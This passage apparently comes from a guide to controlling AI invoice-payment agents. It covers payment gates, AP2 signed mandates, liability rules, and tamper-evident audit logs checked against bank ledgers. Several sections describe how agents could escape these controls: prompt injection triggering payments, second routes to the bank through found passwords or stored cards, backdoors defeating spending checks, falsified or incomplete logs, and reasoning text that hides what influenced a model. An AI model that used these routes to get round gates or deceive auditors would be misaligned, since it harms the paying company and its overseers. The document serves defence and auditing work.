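A gate can enforce only the rules it has been given. R1 to R4 don't cap the company's total payments, so the €6 million day remains possible until the company adds a cap. Rules can also be lost when a written policy is turned into checks. Yu and colleagues' software drew rules from only six of eight sections of the airline policy and eight of 12 sections of the retail policy. A reviewer should go through the written boundary line by line and ask which check enforces each sentence.

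The agent may also have a second route to the bank. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way to send one, including those buried deep in the system. The invoice agent might find the password for the bank's website in an old email, or use a company card stored in the browser. It could also write to a clerk and ask for an urgent transfer. The company can partly test for such routes by sending a payment request directly from the agent's computer and confirming that the bank rejects it.

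The lock in the R3 code makes the second of two simultaneous requests wait until the gate has updated the running total, so the gate can't check both against the same figure. But a lock protects only one copy of the total. If the company runs gates in two data centres and each keeps its own figures, a supplier could receive €40,000 in a day. The gates need a shared total, and a gate that loses contact with it should refuse payments until the connection returns.

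Retries can pay a supplier twice. Suppose the bank executes a payment of €4,000 but its reply gets lost, so the agent submits the request again. Both payments comply with R1 to R4. To prevent this, the gate can give each payment an identifier made from the supplier and the invoice number, and refuse any identifier it has already used. If the identifier changed with each attempt, the gate would miss the duplicate. In NOMOS, an approval covers only one attempt, so a retry needs a new approval, but the approver still has to find out whether the first payment went through. SAGE-Fin's prototype keeps no list of used receipts, so the same receipt could authorise the same action twice, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

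Even a gate that works perfectly can approve the wrong payments if its data is wrong. If a fraudster persuades a clerk to replace a supplier's account number in the payee list, the gate will approve every payment to the fraudster. Errors in the clock, the exchange rates or the record of whether the agent still has access can cause the same problem. Anderson's design excludes this kind of problem by assuming that the system has correctly identified its users. A list that updates itself is particularly risky. Under NOMOS's rule for banking, anyone in the transaction history counts as a known payee, so one successful fraud would make the thief eligible for further payments.

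### Separation of duties across several agents

Several permitted steps can add up to a result that the company would never have permitted. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), written for the accounting firm PwC, gives the example of a technology company that runs agents in four systems. It doesn't name the company or give any data, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens.

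In the story, one agent closes sales, another records the revenue, a third buys outside services to fulfil the contracts and a fourth updates the sales staff's commissions. Each has only the permissions it needs, and every access review passes. But the agents record revenue and update commissions before the full cost of the outside services is visible. After nine months, an audit finds 87 sales on which the company paid more in commission than it earned, although no attacker was involved and no agent broke the rules of its own system.

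Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all of their individual rules and nothing more, which explains why the separate controls didn't help. If no monitor has a rule against the combined result, adding more monitors of the same kind won't prevent it.

The company with the invoice agent could have the same problem if it automated related jobs. One agent might add new suppliers, another raise small orders and a third record deliveries from the suppliers' emails. A fraudster could then use a few convincing emails to become an approved supplier, obtain an order, report a delivery and send an invoice for €4,900. The company would have formally separated the duties among four identities, but everything they relied on would have come from the fraudster.

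A gate could prevent this with a rule about the whole chain, such as releasing a payment only if a person added the supplier or confirmed the delivery. The rule is still a safety property, because the combined record shows the breach at the moment of payment. But the gate needs that record, including who or what made each entry. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend using identifiers that follow a transaction through every system and reviewing separation of duties across the whole chain instead of one system at a time. They also advise companies to control changes to the software that passes work between agents as strictly as changes to any other important financial system.

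In PwC's example, the company could have held each commission until it knew the cost of the outside services, then refused any that was larger than the profit on the sale. That would have stopped all 87 payments, but the sales staff would have waited longer to be paid.

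## Signed payment authorisations

When the invoice agent asks the bank for a payment, the bank can't see the rules the company's own gate applied, and the supplier can't tell whether the agent had permission to order anything. A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. It is sent with the payment so that other firms can check it.

A signer creates a document's digital signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key was used and that the document hasn't changed since. Mandates also use hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's text. Changing even one character changes the hash, so a document that contains another document's hash is linked to that exact text.

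The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open set of rules for such mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards.

### Who does what in AP2

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles, though one firm can play several of them:

- The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the order.
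- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms, for example in a banking app.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a token for a particular purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the payment.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. A language model may not run the trusted surface, and every check must run in ordinary code, even if the merchant uses its own agent.

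There are two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check it. This split protects privacy because the card network doesn't need to know what is in the basket. An agent can also reveal only the relevant entry in a list, so a shop can learn that the user approved it without learning which competitors are on the list.

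If the user is present, they approve the final order and sign a closed mandate, which is tied to a specific transaction. If the user will be away, they sign an open mandate, which contains limits and the agent's public key. The agent later signs a closed mandate with its own private key, committing it to one order, and presents both documents. The user's signature on the open mandate shows that the agent's key is authorised to act within the limits.

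### One purchase from instruction to receipt

AP2's documentation includes sample mandates for a pair of gold trainers that cost $199. With the user absent, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks for one pair from a shop called Demo Merchant, for at most $200. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate with the item and the shop, and an open Payment Mandate with the shop and a maximum of 20,000 cents.
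2. The trusted surface shows the user these terms, confirms who they are, perhaps by fingerprint, and signs both mandates. Each holds the agent's public key (`cnf`) and an expiry time (`exp`), one hour later in the sample. The Payment Mandate also holds the hash of the open Checkout Mandate (`conditional_transaction_id`), so a thief can't use it to pay for something else.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the item, the price and the returns policy.
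4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Both contain the hash of the merchant's checkout (`checkout_hash` in one, `transaction_id` in the other) and the hash of the open mandate they rely on (`sd_hash`).
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the signatures, the agent's key, the amount (`amount_range`) and the shop (`allowed_payees`), then releases a payment token.
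6. The merchant receives the token and both Checkout Mandates. It compares `checkout_hash` with its latest version of the basket, checks the items (`line_items`) and its own name (`allowed_merchants`) against the user's limits, and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks the Payment Mandate again and confirms that it belongs to this checkout.
8. The processor signs a Payment Receipt and the merchant signs a Checkout Receipt with an order number. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers (`reference`).

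Anyone in this chain whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat that limit as failed. They can then ask for the user to come back and approve the order in person.

The same documentation defines the maximum in `amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read the trainers' limit of 20,000 as dollars would approve payments of up to a hundred times the intended limit. A company should therefore test a mandate with a payment just over the limit before relying on it.

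### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key was used to sign particular terms and that nobody has altered them since. The key belongs to either the user or the agent's provider, depending on the set-up. In the first case, the user signs with a credential from an issuer such as a bank. In the second, the provider signs with its own key after its software has obtained the user's consent, so the merchant has to trust that the provider did obtain it.

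The signature doesn't prove that the user understood the terms. The agent drafts the terms, so a hidden instruction could lead it to write $2,000 instead of $200. The trusted surface would correctly display $2,000, but a user who approves without reading would still produce a valid mandate.

A signed mandate also doesn't prove that the agent wasn't deceived within its terms. The trainers' mandate leaves little room for deception because it names one product and one shop, but a mandate for any running shoe under $200 leaves much more. In Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Ginny Fahs cites studies in which an item's position on a page, or claims written to appeal to language models, could sway an agent's choice. AP2's designers also list this threat, and respond that the mandate's limits cap the damage even when the agent chooses badly.

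A signature can't show that the merchant sent a genuine item in the right size. The merchant's signature proves only what it offered and at what price, and the Checkout Receipt proves only that the merchant accepted the order.

AP2's protection against double spending also has a weakness. Suppose a hidden instruction leads the agent to sign two orders for the trainers under the same open mandate. Each $199 order complies with the limits, but the user pays $398. The specification forbids the agent to sign a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The compulsory protection therefore depends on the agent, which the designers treat as a possible attacker. They suggest keeping the agent's key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing it,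 which amounts to a gate. A reviewer should also ask the credential provider whether it rejects duplicates.

### The invoice agent's rules as a mandate

AP2 started with cards and similar payment methods. Its designers plan to add bank transfers, which suit most supplier invoices better. The company's rules would translate only in part:

| Rule | Closest term in AP2 | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
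| R1, approved payees | `allowed_payees` | A payee has an identifier, a name and perhaps a website, so the identifier must stand for one bank account |
| R2, €5,000 per payment | `amount_range` | Nothing, if everyone counts in cents |
| R3, €20,000 per payee and day | `budget` | The budget covers the whole life of the mandate, not one day |
| R4, no payment after revocation | `exp`, the expiry time | None of the payment limits covers early withdrawal |
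| R5, genuine invoices for goods received | `line_items` | The supplier's signature doesn't prove delivery |

To enforce R3 with these terms, the company could issue a separate mandate for each supplier each day, with a budget of €20,000 and an expiry at midnight. With 300 suppliers, that means 300 signatures every morning. Nobody would read them all, so the company would probably let software sign, and the signatures would then prove only that the software had certain settings.

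Short-lived mandates also help with R4, since a forgotten one soon stops working. But expiry is a slow way to stop an agent. In the trainers example, the open mandates last an hour, and the agent signs the payment 13 seconds after the user signs them.

### How the documents serve in a dispute

Under AP2, an investigator should repeat the merchant's checks, recalculate the hash of the checkout, and confirm that the Payment Mandate refers to the same checkout. Each receipt must also match its closed mandate. If everything matches, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and each firm saw.

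The signed mandates settle some disputes quickly. If the shop charged $219, the Payment Mandate shows that the agent approved only $199. If the user says they never wanted gold trainers, the open Checkout Mandate shows what they signed. If the parcel never arrived, the mandates establish what the shop owed the user, but the investigator has to look elsewhere for proof of delivery.

The evidence is split between the merchant, which has the checkout documents, and the credential provider and processor, which have the payment documents. The agent may have both, but a cautious investigator wouldn't rely on its copy alone. Version 0.2 has no automatic way for a bank to request the checkout documents and sets no minimum period for keeping the records. Mastercard has a similar scheme called Verifiable Intent, which also lets firms reveal only the details that a fraud check or dispute requires.

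### Identifying the agent and paying per request

A mandate limits what an agent can do but does not establish that the agent is trustworthy. AP2's *Privacy and Security* calls the agent's identity a critical new signal for fraud analysis, but version 0.2 leaves merchants to decide which agents to accept. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses that question by letting a firm recognise and authenticate the agent contacting it. This helps to keep out impostors, but a genuine agent that has read a malicious invoice would still pass authentication.

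Two other protocols let software pay for online services as it uses them. With x402, an agent requests something such as a data feed, and the server replies with a "payment required" code and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats its request. The Machine Payments Protocol, by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo, extends this pattern. The server issues a challenge, the agent returns a payment credential, and the server replies with a receipt. For frequent small charges, the agent can set money aside once and then sign a voucher for each use. The server can also tie a payment to the exact content of a request, so nobody can reuse the credential for a different request. The invoice agent's bank could not use either protocol to check whether a supplier's bill was genuine.

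Mao and colleagues found that the Machine Payments Protocol was the most mature of these protocols by early 2026, with a live service on Tempo's network. Coinbase and other early adopters were using x402, which was not yet a formal standard, while AP2 had no widely adopted implementation. Card networks have since entered the same market. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* describes Mastercard's plans for Agent Pay for Machines, which is meant for large numbers of very small payments between agents.

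Rival schemes could leave a company with a mandate that its suppliers can't read. Visa, Mastercard and others have formed a standards group. In American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, the commentator Bareisis argues that the different approaches will have to converge to reach scale.

#### Know-your-agent pilots

Banks have long had to establish who their customers are, and "know your agent" applies the same idea to software agents. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots, one of which closely resembles the invoice agent. In that pilot, Visa, BILL (a finance software company) and Billtrust (a payments firm) let agents start and complete payments of approved invoices. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. The pilot tests whether the firms can recognise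 an agent. It does not test the hardest part of R5, which is left to an earlier step because the invoices are already approved.

The other pilot used a signed mandate. An agent run by Hyundai Card managed the euros in an account at Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan, and could request currency trades. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with the mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then execute the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it. Wee Kee Toh, Kinexys's head of insights, doesn't say whether a language model or ordinary code made the comparison, but AP2 would require ordinary code.

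Only the first phase of the Kinexys pilot is complete, and it covered just two agents dealing with each other. Daly gives no error or fraud rates for either pilot, so the pilots are evidence that the connections work, but not yet that they withstand attack. Lev Brodsky of the payments firm FinteqHub told Daly that agent payments will remain limited to cases with prior human approval until such checks are widespread. One obstacle is that fraud systems look for signs of automation. A purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious, but it is normal for an agent.

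### Twelve routes from one failure to another

A mandate protects one part of a longer chain. Mao and colleagues studied how a failure in one part, such as a tool, causes harm in another, such as a payment. They searched two academic databases with 23 phrases, found 1,237 unique records and kept 37. They then added 105 works by following references and selecting protocol documents, industry reports and other material that the databases cover poorly. About three quarters of the collection came from outside the systematic search, and another team might have chosen differently.

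The researchers listed the layers of a financial agent and asked, for each pair, whether a failure in the first layer could harm the second while bypassing the second's own defences. They identified 12 such routes. Two people also independently labelled a sample of 30 entries. Their agreement was high, at 0.83 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but only 17 entries had full labels from both.

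| Route | How the harm spreads | The survey's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to transaction | A hidden instruction triggers a signed payment | Immediate risk |
| Tool to reasoning | False data leads to a bad decision | Immediate risk |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes the payment after a good decision | Immediate risk |
| Supply chain to integrity | A corrupted plug-in quietly alters payments | Immediate risk |
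| Prompt to key | A hidden instruction gets around the protection of a signing key | Not ranked |
| Agent to market | A counterparty exploits the model's biases in negotiation | Not ranked |
| Identity to market | Fake identities build trust, then manipulate a market | Not ranked |
| Price feed to position | Small false changes in data add up to a large loss | Slow and hard to detect |
| Negotiation to compliance | Split payments stay below reporting thresholds | Slow and hard to detect |
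| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest assessors release money held for unfinished work | Slow; also marked speculative |
| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | Speculative |
| Regulation to integrity | A gap in regulation allows money laundering | Speculative |

The survey calls the escrow route speculative in its account of methods but not in its later discussion. It attributes the label to a shortage of direct evidence, yet it lists two directly supporting works for that route and only one for several routes that it doesn't call speculative, including prompt to key. The label is therefore a rough guide at best.

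Mandates help most with the tool-to-transaction route. If the invoice agent correctly decides to pay a supplier €480 and a compromised tool then replaces the account number, a bank that checks the signed mandate will find that the new account doesn't match. If a hidden instruction misleads the agent, the mandate limits the loss but can't prevent a bad payment within its limits. A false delivery record is worse, because the agent would sign a valid mandate for goods that never came. Mao and colleagues conclude that no protocol they compared covers the whole chain. Their description of AP2 is based on an earlier proposal and includes escrow, which version 0.2 lacks, but their conclusion still holds for that version.

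### The banks' warning

AP2's designers say that accountability for a transaction must be unambiguous, but their stated aim is more modest: to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is liable. In September 2026, the market was still far from unambiguous accountability, according to six banks: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports their warning that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers liked the idea of shopping agents but didn't know whom to turn to if something went wrong.

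PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority they granted, and what happened before and after payment. AP2 records the authority well but the rest only partly. It records the terms that the user signed but, by design, keeps the user's conversation with the agent private. If the user asked for waterproof shoes and the agent left "waterproof" out of the mandate, the signed documents would not show the mistake. The receipts cover nothing after the order and the payment.

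The banks also worry about agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites, or that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent that types in card details needs no mandate. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have already detected personal agents at work inside customers' accounts. The banks also have a commercial interest, because payment firms were already building agent services when the banks published their principles, as Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*

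### Who bears the loss

GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate liability for agent payments, but that practical proof of who delegated what to whom is missing. The main rules in Britain and the United States partly support this view, although they were written with people in mind.

In Britain, under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series that includes it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer bears at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. An open mandate appears to give consent to any payment within its limits. But under the regulations, a record of someone using a customer's card or login does not necessarily prove consent, so a valid signature may not either. The Payments Association's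 *Agentic commerce in UK retail* treats liability for a disputed £2,000 agent purchase as an open question and describes merchants as waiting to be told what to move towards. The Treasury has included agent payments in a consultation on new payment rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. If they report a lost or stolen card within two business days, they lose at most $50. However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If a court applied that exception to an agent or its provider, a consumer who had handed over a bank password could bear the cost of the agent's mistakes.

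The invoice agent's owner has less protection because it is a business. In Britain, all but the smallest firms can agree with their bank to give up several of these rights. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers most business transfers. Under it, the company usually bears the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to. An exception applies if the thief got no help or access from inside the company, but it would be hard to use when the request came from the company's own agent.

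Article 4A also requires the bank to have followed any written instruction from the customer that restricts which payments the bank may accept, provided the instruction arrived in time and doesn't conflict with their agreement. A signed mandate with a maximum of $5,000 could be such an instruction. If the bank paid $6,000, the customer would have a good argument that the bank should bear the loss. The same mandate would help the bank if a forged invoice led the agent to pay $4,900 to an approved supplier.

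## Audit trails

A mandate shows what the company allowed the agent to pay. To find out what the agent did, the company and its bank need an audit trail, a record from which others can reconstruct the agent's actions, the authority behind them and their results. An audit trail can show whether the agent has paid a stranger, but not that it never will. It also can't block a payment, so the company still needs a gate.

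A reviewer can still use an audit trail as evidence in several ways:

- It can show that the gate checked every payment. The guarantee for R1 to R4 depends on this.
- It can reveal violations, including breaches of R5 that surface only when a stock count disagrees with a delivery note.
- It supplies data for later estimates. A month of clean payments lowers the 3/n bound, and the gate's refusals show how often the model proposed something forbidden.
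- It helps to settle who was responsible for a wrong payment.

### What one entry should hold

| Field | What it lets an investigator establish |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Whether the payment came before or after a revocation |
| Agent and model version | Which software made the proposal |
| Person or unit represented | For whom the agent acted |
| Inputs read | Which invoice, order and delivery record the agent had |
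| Action proposed | What the model asked for, including the account and amount |
| Rule version | Which limits applied at that moment |
| Gate decision | Whether each check ran, and its result |
| Approval | Who authorised the payment, and whether they saw this one |
| Bank reference | Which transaction at the bank belongs to this entry |
| Result | Whether the money left |

An entry for one invoice might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

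```
{
  "entry": 48213,
  "payment_id": "S017/INV-7741",
  "time": "2026-11-17T10:42:07Z",
  "agent": "invoice-agent-03",
  "agent_version": "2.8.1",
  "model": "example-model-2026-10-01",
  "acts_for": "Accounts Payable, Dublin",
  "inputs": [
    {"kind": "invoice",  "id": "INV-7741", "sha256": "b1c9...04e7"},
    {"kind": "order",    "id": "PO-3320",  "sha256": "77fa...9d12"},
    {"kind": "delivery", "id": "GR-5108",  "sha256": "0e4d...c3a8"}
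  ],
  "proposed": {"action": "pay", "account": "ACC-017",
               "amount": "4200.00", "currency": "EUR"},
  "rules": "boundary-7",
  "payee_list": "2026-11-17/1",
  "gate": {"R1": "pass", "R2": "pass", "R3": "pass", "R4": "pass",
           "paid_today_before": "12000.00",
           "order_match": "pass", "decision": "ALLOW"},
  "approval": {"this_payment": "none",
               "standing_authority": "AP-2026-11", "granted_by": "m.keane"},
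  "sent_to_bank": {"account": "ACC-017", "amount": "4200.00"},
  "bank_reference": "BK-20261117-5523",
  "result": "executed",
  "result_time": "2026-11-17T10:42:09Z",
  "previous_hash": "5c1e...77b0",
  "hash": "e92a...1f36"
}
```

The sample combines two records that the gate would write separately. The gate should write everything up to the approval before it contacts the bank, then add the rest under the same `payment_id` when the bank replies. If it wrote nothing until the reply came, a crash in between could leave a payment with no entry.

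*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. Without account numbers, for example, a log can't show whether any payment complied with R1. Such fields are easy to leave out. A September 2026 draft on agent identity from the IETF, which writes internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. According to Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), these include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient.

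The sample records the account and amount twice, once as the agent proposed them and once as the gate sent them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also separates what the model proposed from what ran. If a compromised tool changes the account after a correct decision, the two fields will differ, and the investigator knows to look at the tool instead of the model.

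Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the one relevant safety check and got 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant. A search on the structured field returned only the relevant check. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so a real investigation would be messier.

### Integrity

An audit trail has integrity if nobody can change it without others noticing. The usual way to ensure this is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry depends on the hash of the one before. Real systems use a function called SHA-256, which is too laborious to work out by hand. A simplified version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount and the account number, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

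| Entry | Payment | Hash as first written | Hash if entry 2 said €490 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €430 to account 17 | 447 | 447 |
| 2 | €4,900 to account 23 | 052 | 642 |
| 3 | €1,200 to account 17 | 581 | 711 |

For entry 2, the sum is 7 × 447 + 4,900 + 23 = 8,052, which gives 052. For entry 3, it is 7 × 52 + 1,200 + 17 = 1,581, which gives 581.

Suppose someone who stole the €4,900 changes entry 2 to €490. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash gets 642, but the stored hash is 052. If the thief replaces that hash too, entry 3's stored hash is wrong, because it should now be 711. The thief therefore has to recalculate the hash of every later entry. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, 581, would notice the change.

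Only the last three digits count in the toy function, so changing €4,900 to €5,900 would leave all the hashes unchanged. SHA-256 is built to avoid this weakness, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same SHA-256 hash.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, each row's hash covers the previous row's hash, a sequence number and the row's content. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break, including whether it is a missing sequence number or an altered row. As in the toy example, if an administrator rewrites the entire table, the change can be detected only by checking the table against a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere.

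#### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check if an auditor wants only one entry, because the auditor needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries, whose hashes are h1 to h4, the steps are:

```
h12  = H(h1, h2)
h34  = H(h3, h4)
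root = H(h12, h34)
```

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the company gives the auditor the entry, h4 and h12. The auditor calculates h3, then h34, then the root, and compares it with a root that somebody else has kept. The other three entries stay private. For a day's 1,000 payments, each proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof. Websites' security certificates already depend on public logs of this type.

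#### Who keeps the latest hash

The company can send the latest root to its auditor, store it with a cloud provider that blocks deletion, or have a timestamping service sign it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates, sends the log to a timestamping service in batches. If the EU recognises the service as qualified, EU law presumes that the timestamped data is intact.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the root on a blockchain instead. They argue that this is worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the root. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient. The invoice agent's owner already has an auditor whom its bank would probably accept, so regularly sending the root to that auditor should be enough.

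The researchers tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because in their design each entry stores only its predecessor's hash, and nothing followed the last one. Adding Merkle trees exposed changes to the last entry too. When the researchers wrote two different histories that were each consistent, only the comparison with the published roots exposed the second one.

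An outside copy of the log's hash protects only the entries written before the company sent it. An attacker who takes over the logging computer can rewrite entries made since the last copy and write false ones from then on. Sending the hash more often leaves fewer entries to rewrite but does not stop the attacker from writing false ones.

#### What it costs

In the same tests, recording an event with all the protections took about 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 millionths of a second and 272 bytes for plain logging. Preparing the blockchain transaction for each batch of 100 events took around 30 thousandths of a second. If each invoice produced ten events, the invoice agent would generate 10,000 events a day, or about 5 MB. Publishing a root for every 100 events would then mean a new root about every five minutes over an eight-hour day. At the fees the researchers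 assumed, this would cost about $0.23 a day on a cheap secondary blockchain and nearly $700 a day on the main Ethereum network.

Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a gate that also signs and chains its records. A delay that short doesn't matter for an agent that makes a payment every 29 seconds. Delay therefore isn't a good reason for a company to leave out these protections, though somebody still has to build them and manage the keys.

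### Completeness

A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log that a coding agent's scaffold keeps, and made the scaffold falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its own check in all 28 runs.

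Logs can also lose entries when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time in the set-up that Dai and colleagues studied. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each log looked orderly. The researchers examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

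Reading a log closely is not a reliable way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, taking some care over the changes, as a thief would. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Zhao proves that checking an agent's log alone cannot show whether the agent recorded everything it did. Suppose the log holds two valid payments, A and B. In one history, the agent made only those two. In another, it also made payment C to a stranger and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer. If that answer is "no violations", it is wrong in the second history. Signatures and outside copies of the hash don't change this, because they protect only A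 and B. *Mandato* describes its log as letting an auditor verify completeness without trusting the company that runs it. By Zhao's argument, an auditor could verify that no entries are missing from those the agent logged, but not that the agent logged all its actions.

#### Comparing the log with the bank's ledger

The solution is a second record that the agent and its operators can't write to. For payments, one already exists, because the bank keeps its own ledger. The company should compare the two in both directions, as in this invented example:

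| Payment | Company's log | Bank's ledger | Possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €4,200 to account 17 | €4,200 to account 17 | The records agree |
| 2 | €480 to account 23 | €480 to account 91 | Something changed the account after the gate's check |
| 3 | €900 to account 17 | Nothing | The payment is late, the bank rejected it, or the entry is false |
| 4 | Nothing | €4,900 to account 91 | The agent or a person used another route, or the log lost an entry |

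The hash chain would verify in all four cases. The fourth is the most serious, since it may mean that someone can pay without going through the gate. A weekly sample drawn from the company's own log could never include that case.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work for coding agents. They kept a separate ledger of all traffic between the scaffold and the model, and of every program the agent ran. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or altered entries wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. In an earlier test on five log formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, until the researchers added exceptions for text that scaffolds legitimately write themselves. A company can expect similar false alarms at first, for example from bank fees or payments that cross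 midnight. The ledger, as the researchers stored it, took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check.

The researchers also asked a model that knew the rules to get false entries past the comparison. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, in which each ledger entry could match only one log entry, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. The invoice agent's owner should likewise let each bank reference match only one log entry. Otherwise, someone could use one real payment to explain two entries.

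Zhao distinguishes claims that the evidence contradicts, supports or leaves undecidable. To contradict the claim "the agent never broke R1", the company needs a complete payee list and one payment, demonstrably made by the agent, to an account that isn't on the list. To support the claim, the company needs evidence that no payment is missing and must check every payment.

The bank's ledger can supply that evidence only for accounts at that bank. If the agent also found a company card, payments on that card would be in another firm's records. Proposals that the gate refused never reach any bank, so checking the count of refusals requires a different second record, which the model provider may have. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them exactly matched the researchers' own ledger.

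For R5, the second record has to come from the warehouse, and it is only as good as the people who count the boxes.

### Attribution

If the agent and three clerks share a login at the bank, the ledger will show only the shared account, not which of them made the fourth payment in the table. Zhao describes a similar hypothetical case in which a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual software, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Without another record, such as the identity of the program that connected, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rule.

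Each agent should have its own credentials, not shared with any person or other agent. If a company runs several copies of an invoice agent, each copy needs its own credentials too. Separate credentials help identify who took an action, but they don't prove it, because somebody may have stolen them.

Records of approvals need the same care. In another of Zhao's invented cases, a log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window before an email went out, but the company's authorisation server has no record of permission. The agent's own software wrote the log entry, so the entry proves only that the software registered a click. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action. The invoice agent's sample entry avoids the problem by recording that nobody approved this payment and naming the person who granted the standing authority.

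When agents pass work to each other, the last agent's log may show what it did but not who asked for it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that gives a task to a second one, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's request but not the first agent's instruction. To preserve the link between the two, Bindschaedler and colleagues put the hash of the instructing agent's log entry into the entry of the agent that carries out the work.

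Working out afterwards which agent wrote what works much less well. Nian and colleagues report on a technique that hides a faint statistical signature in each agent's choice of words. Under normal test conditions, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, though other methods did worse.

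### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

The sample entry has no field for the agent's reasons. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may leave out what influenced the model, so an investigator who reads it as an explanation could be misled.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often, but the company would need evidence of that for the model it uses.

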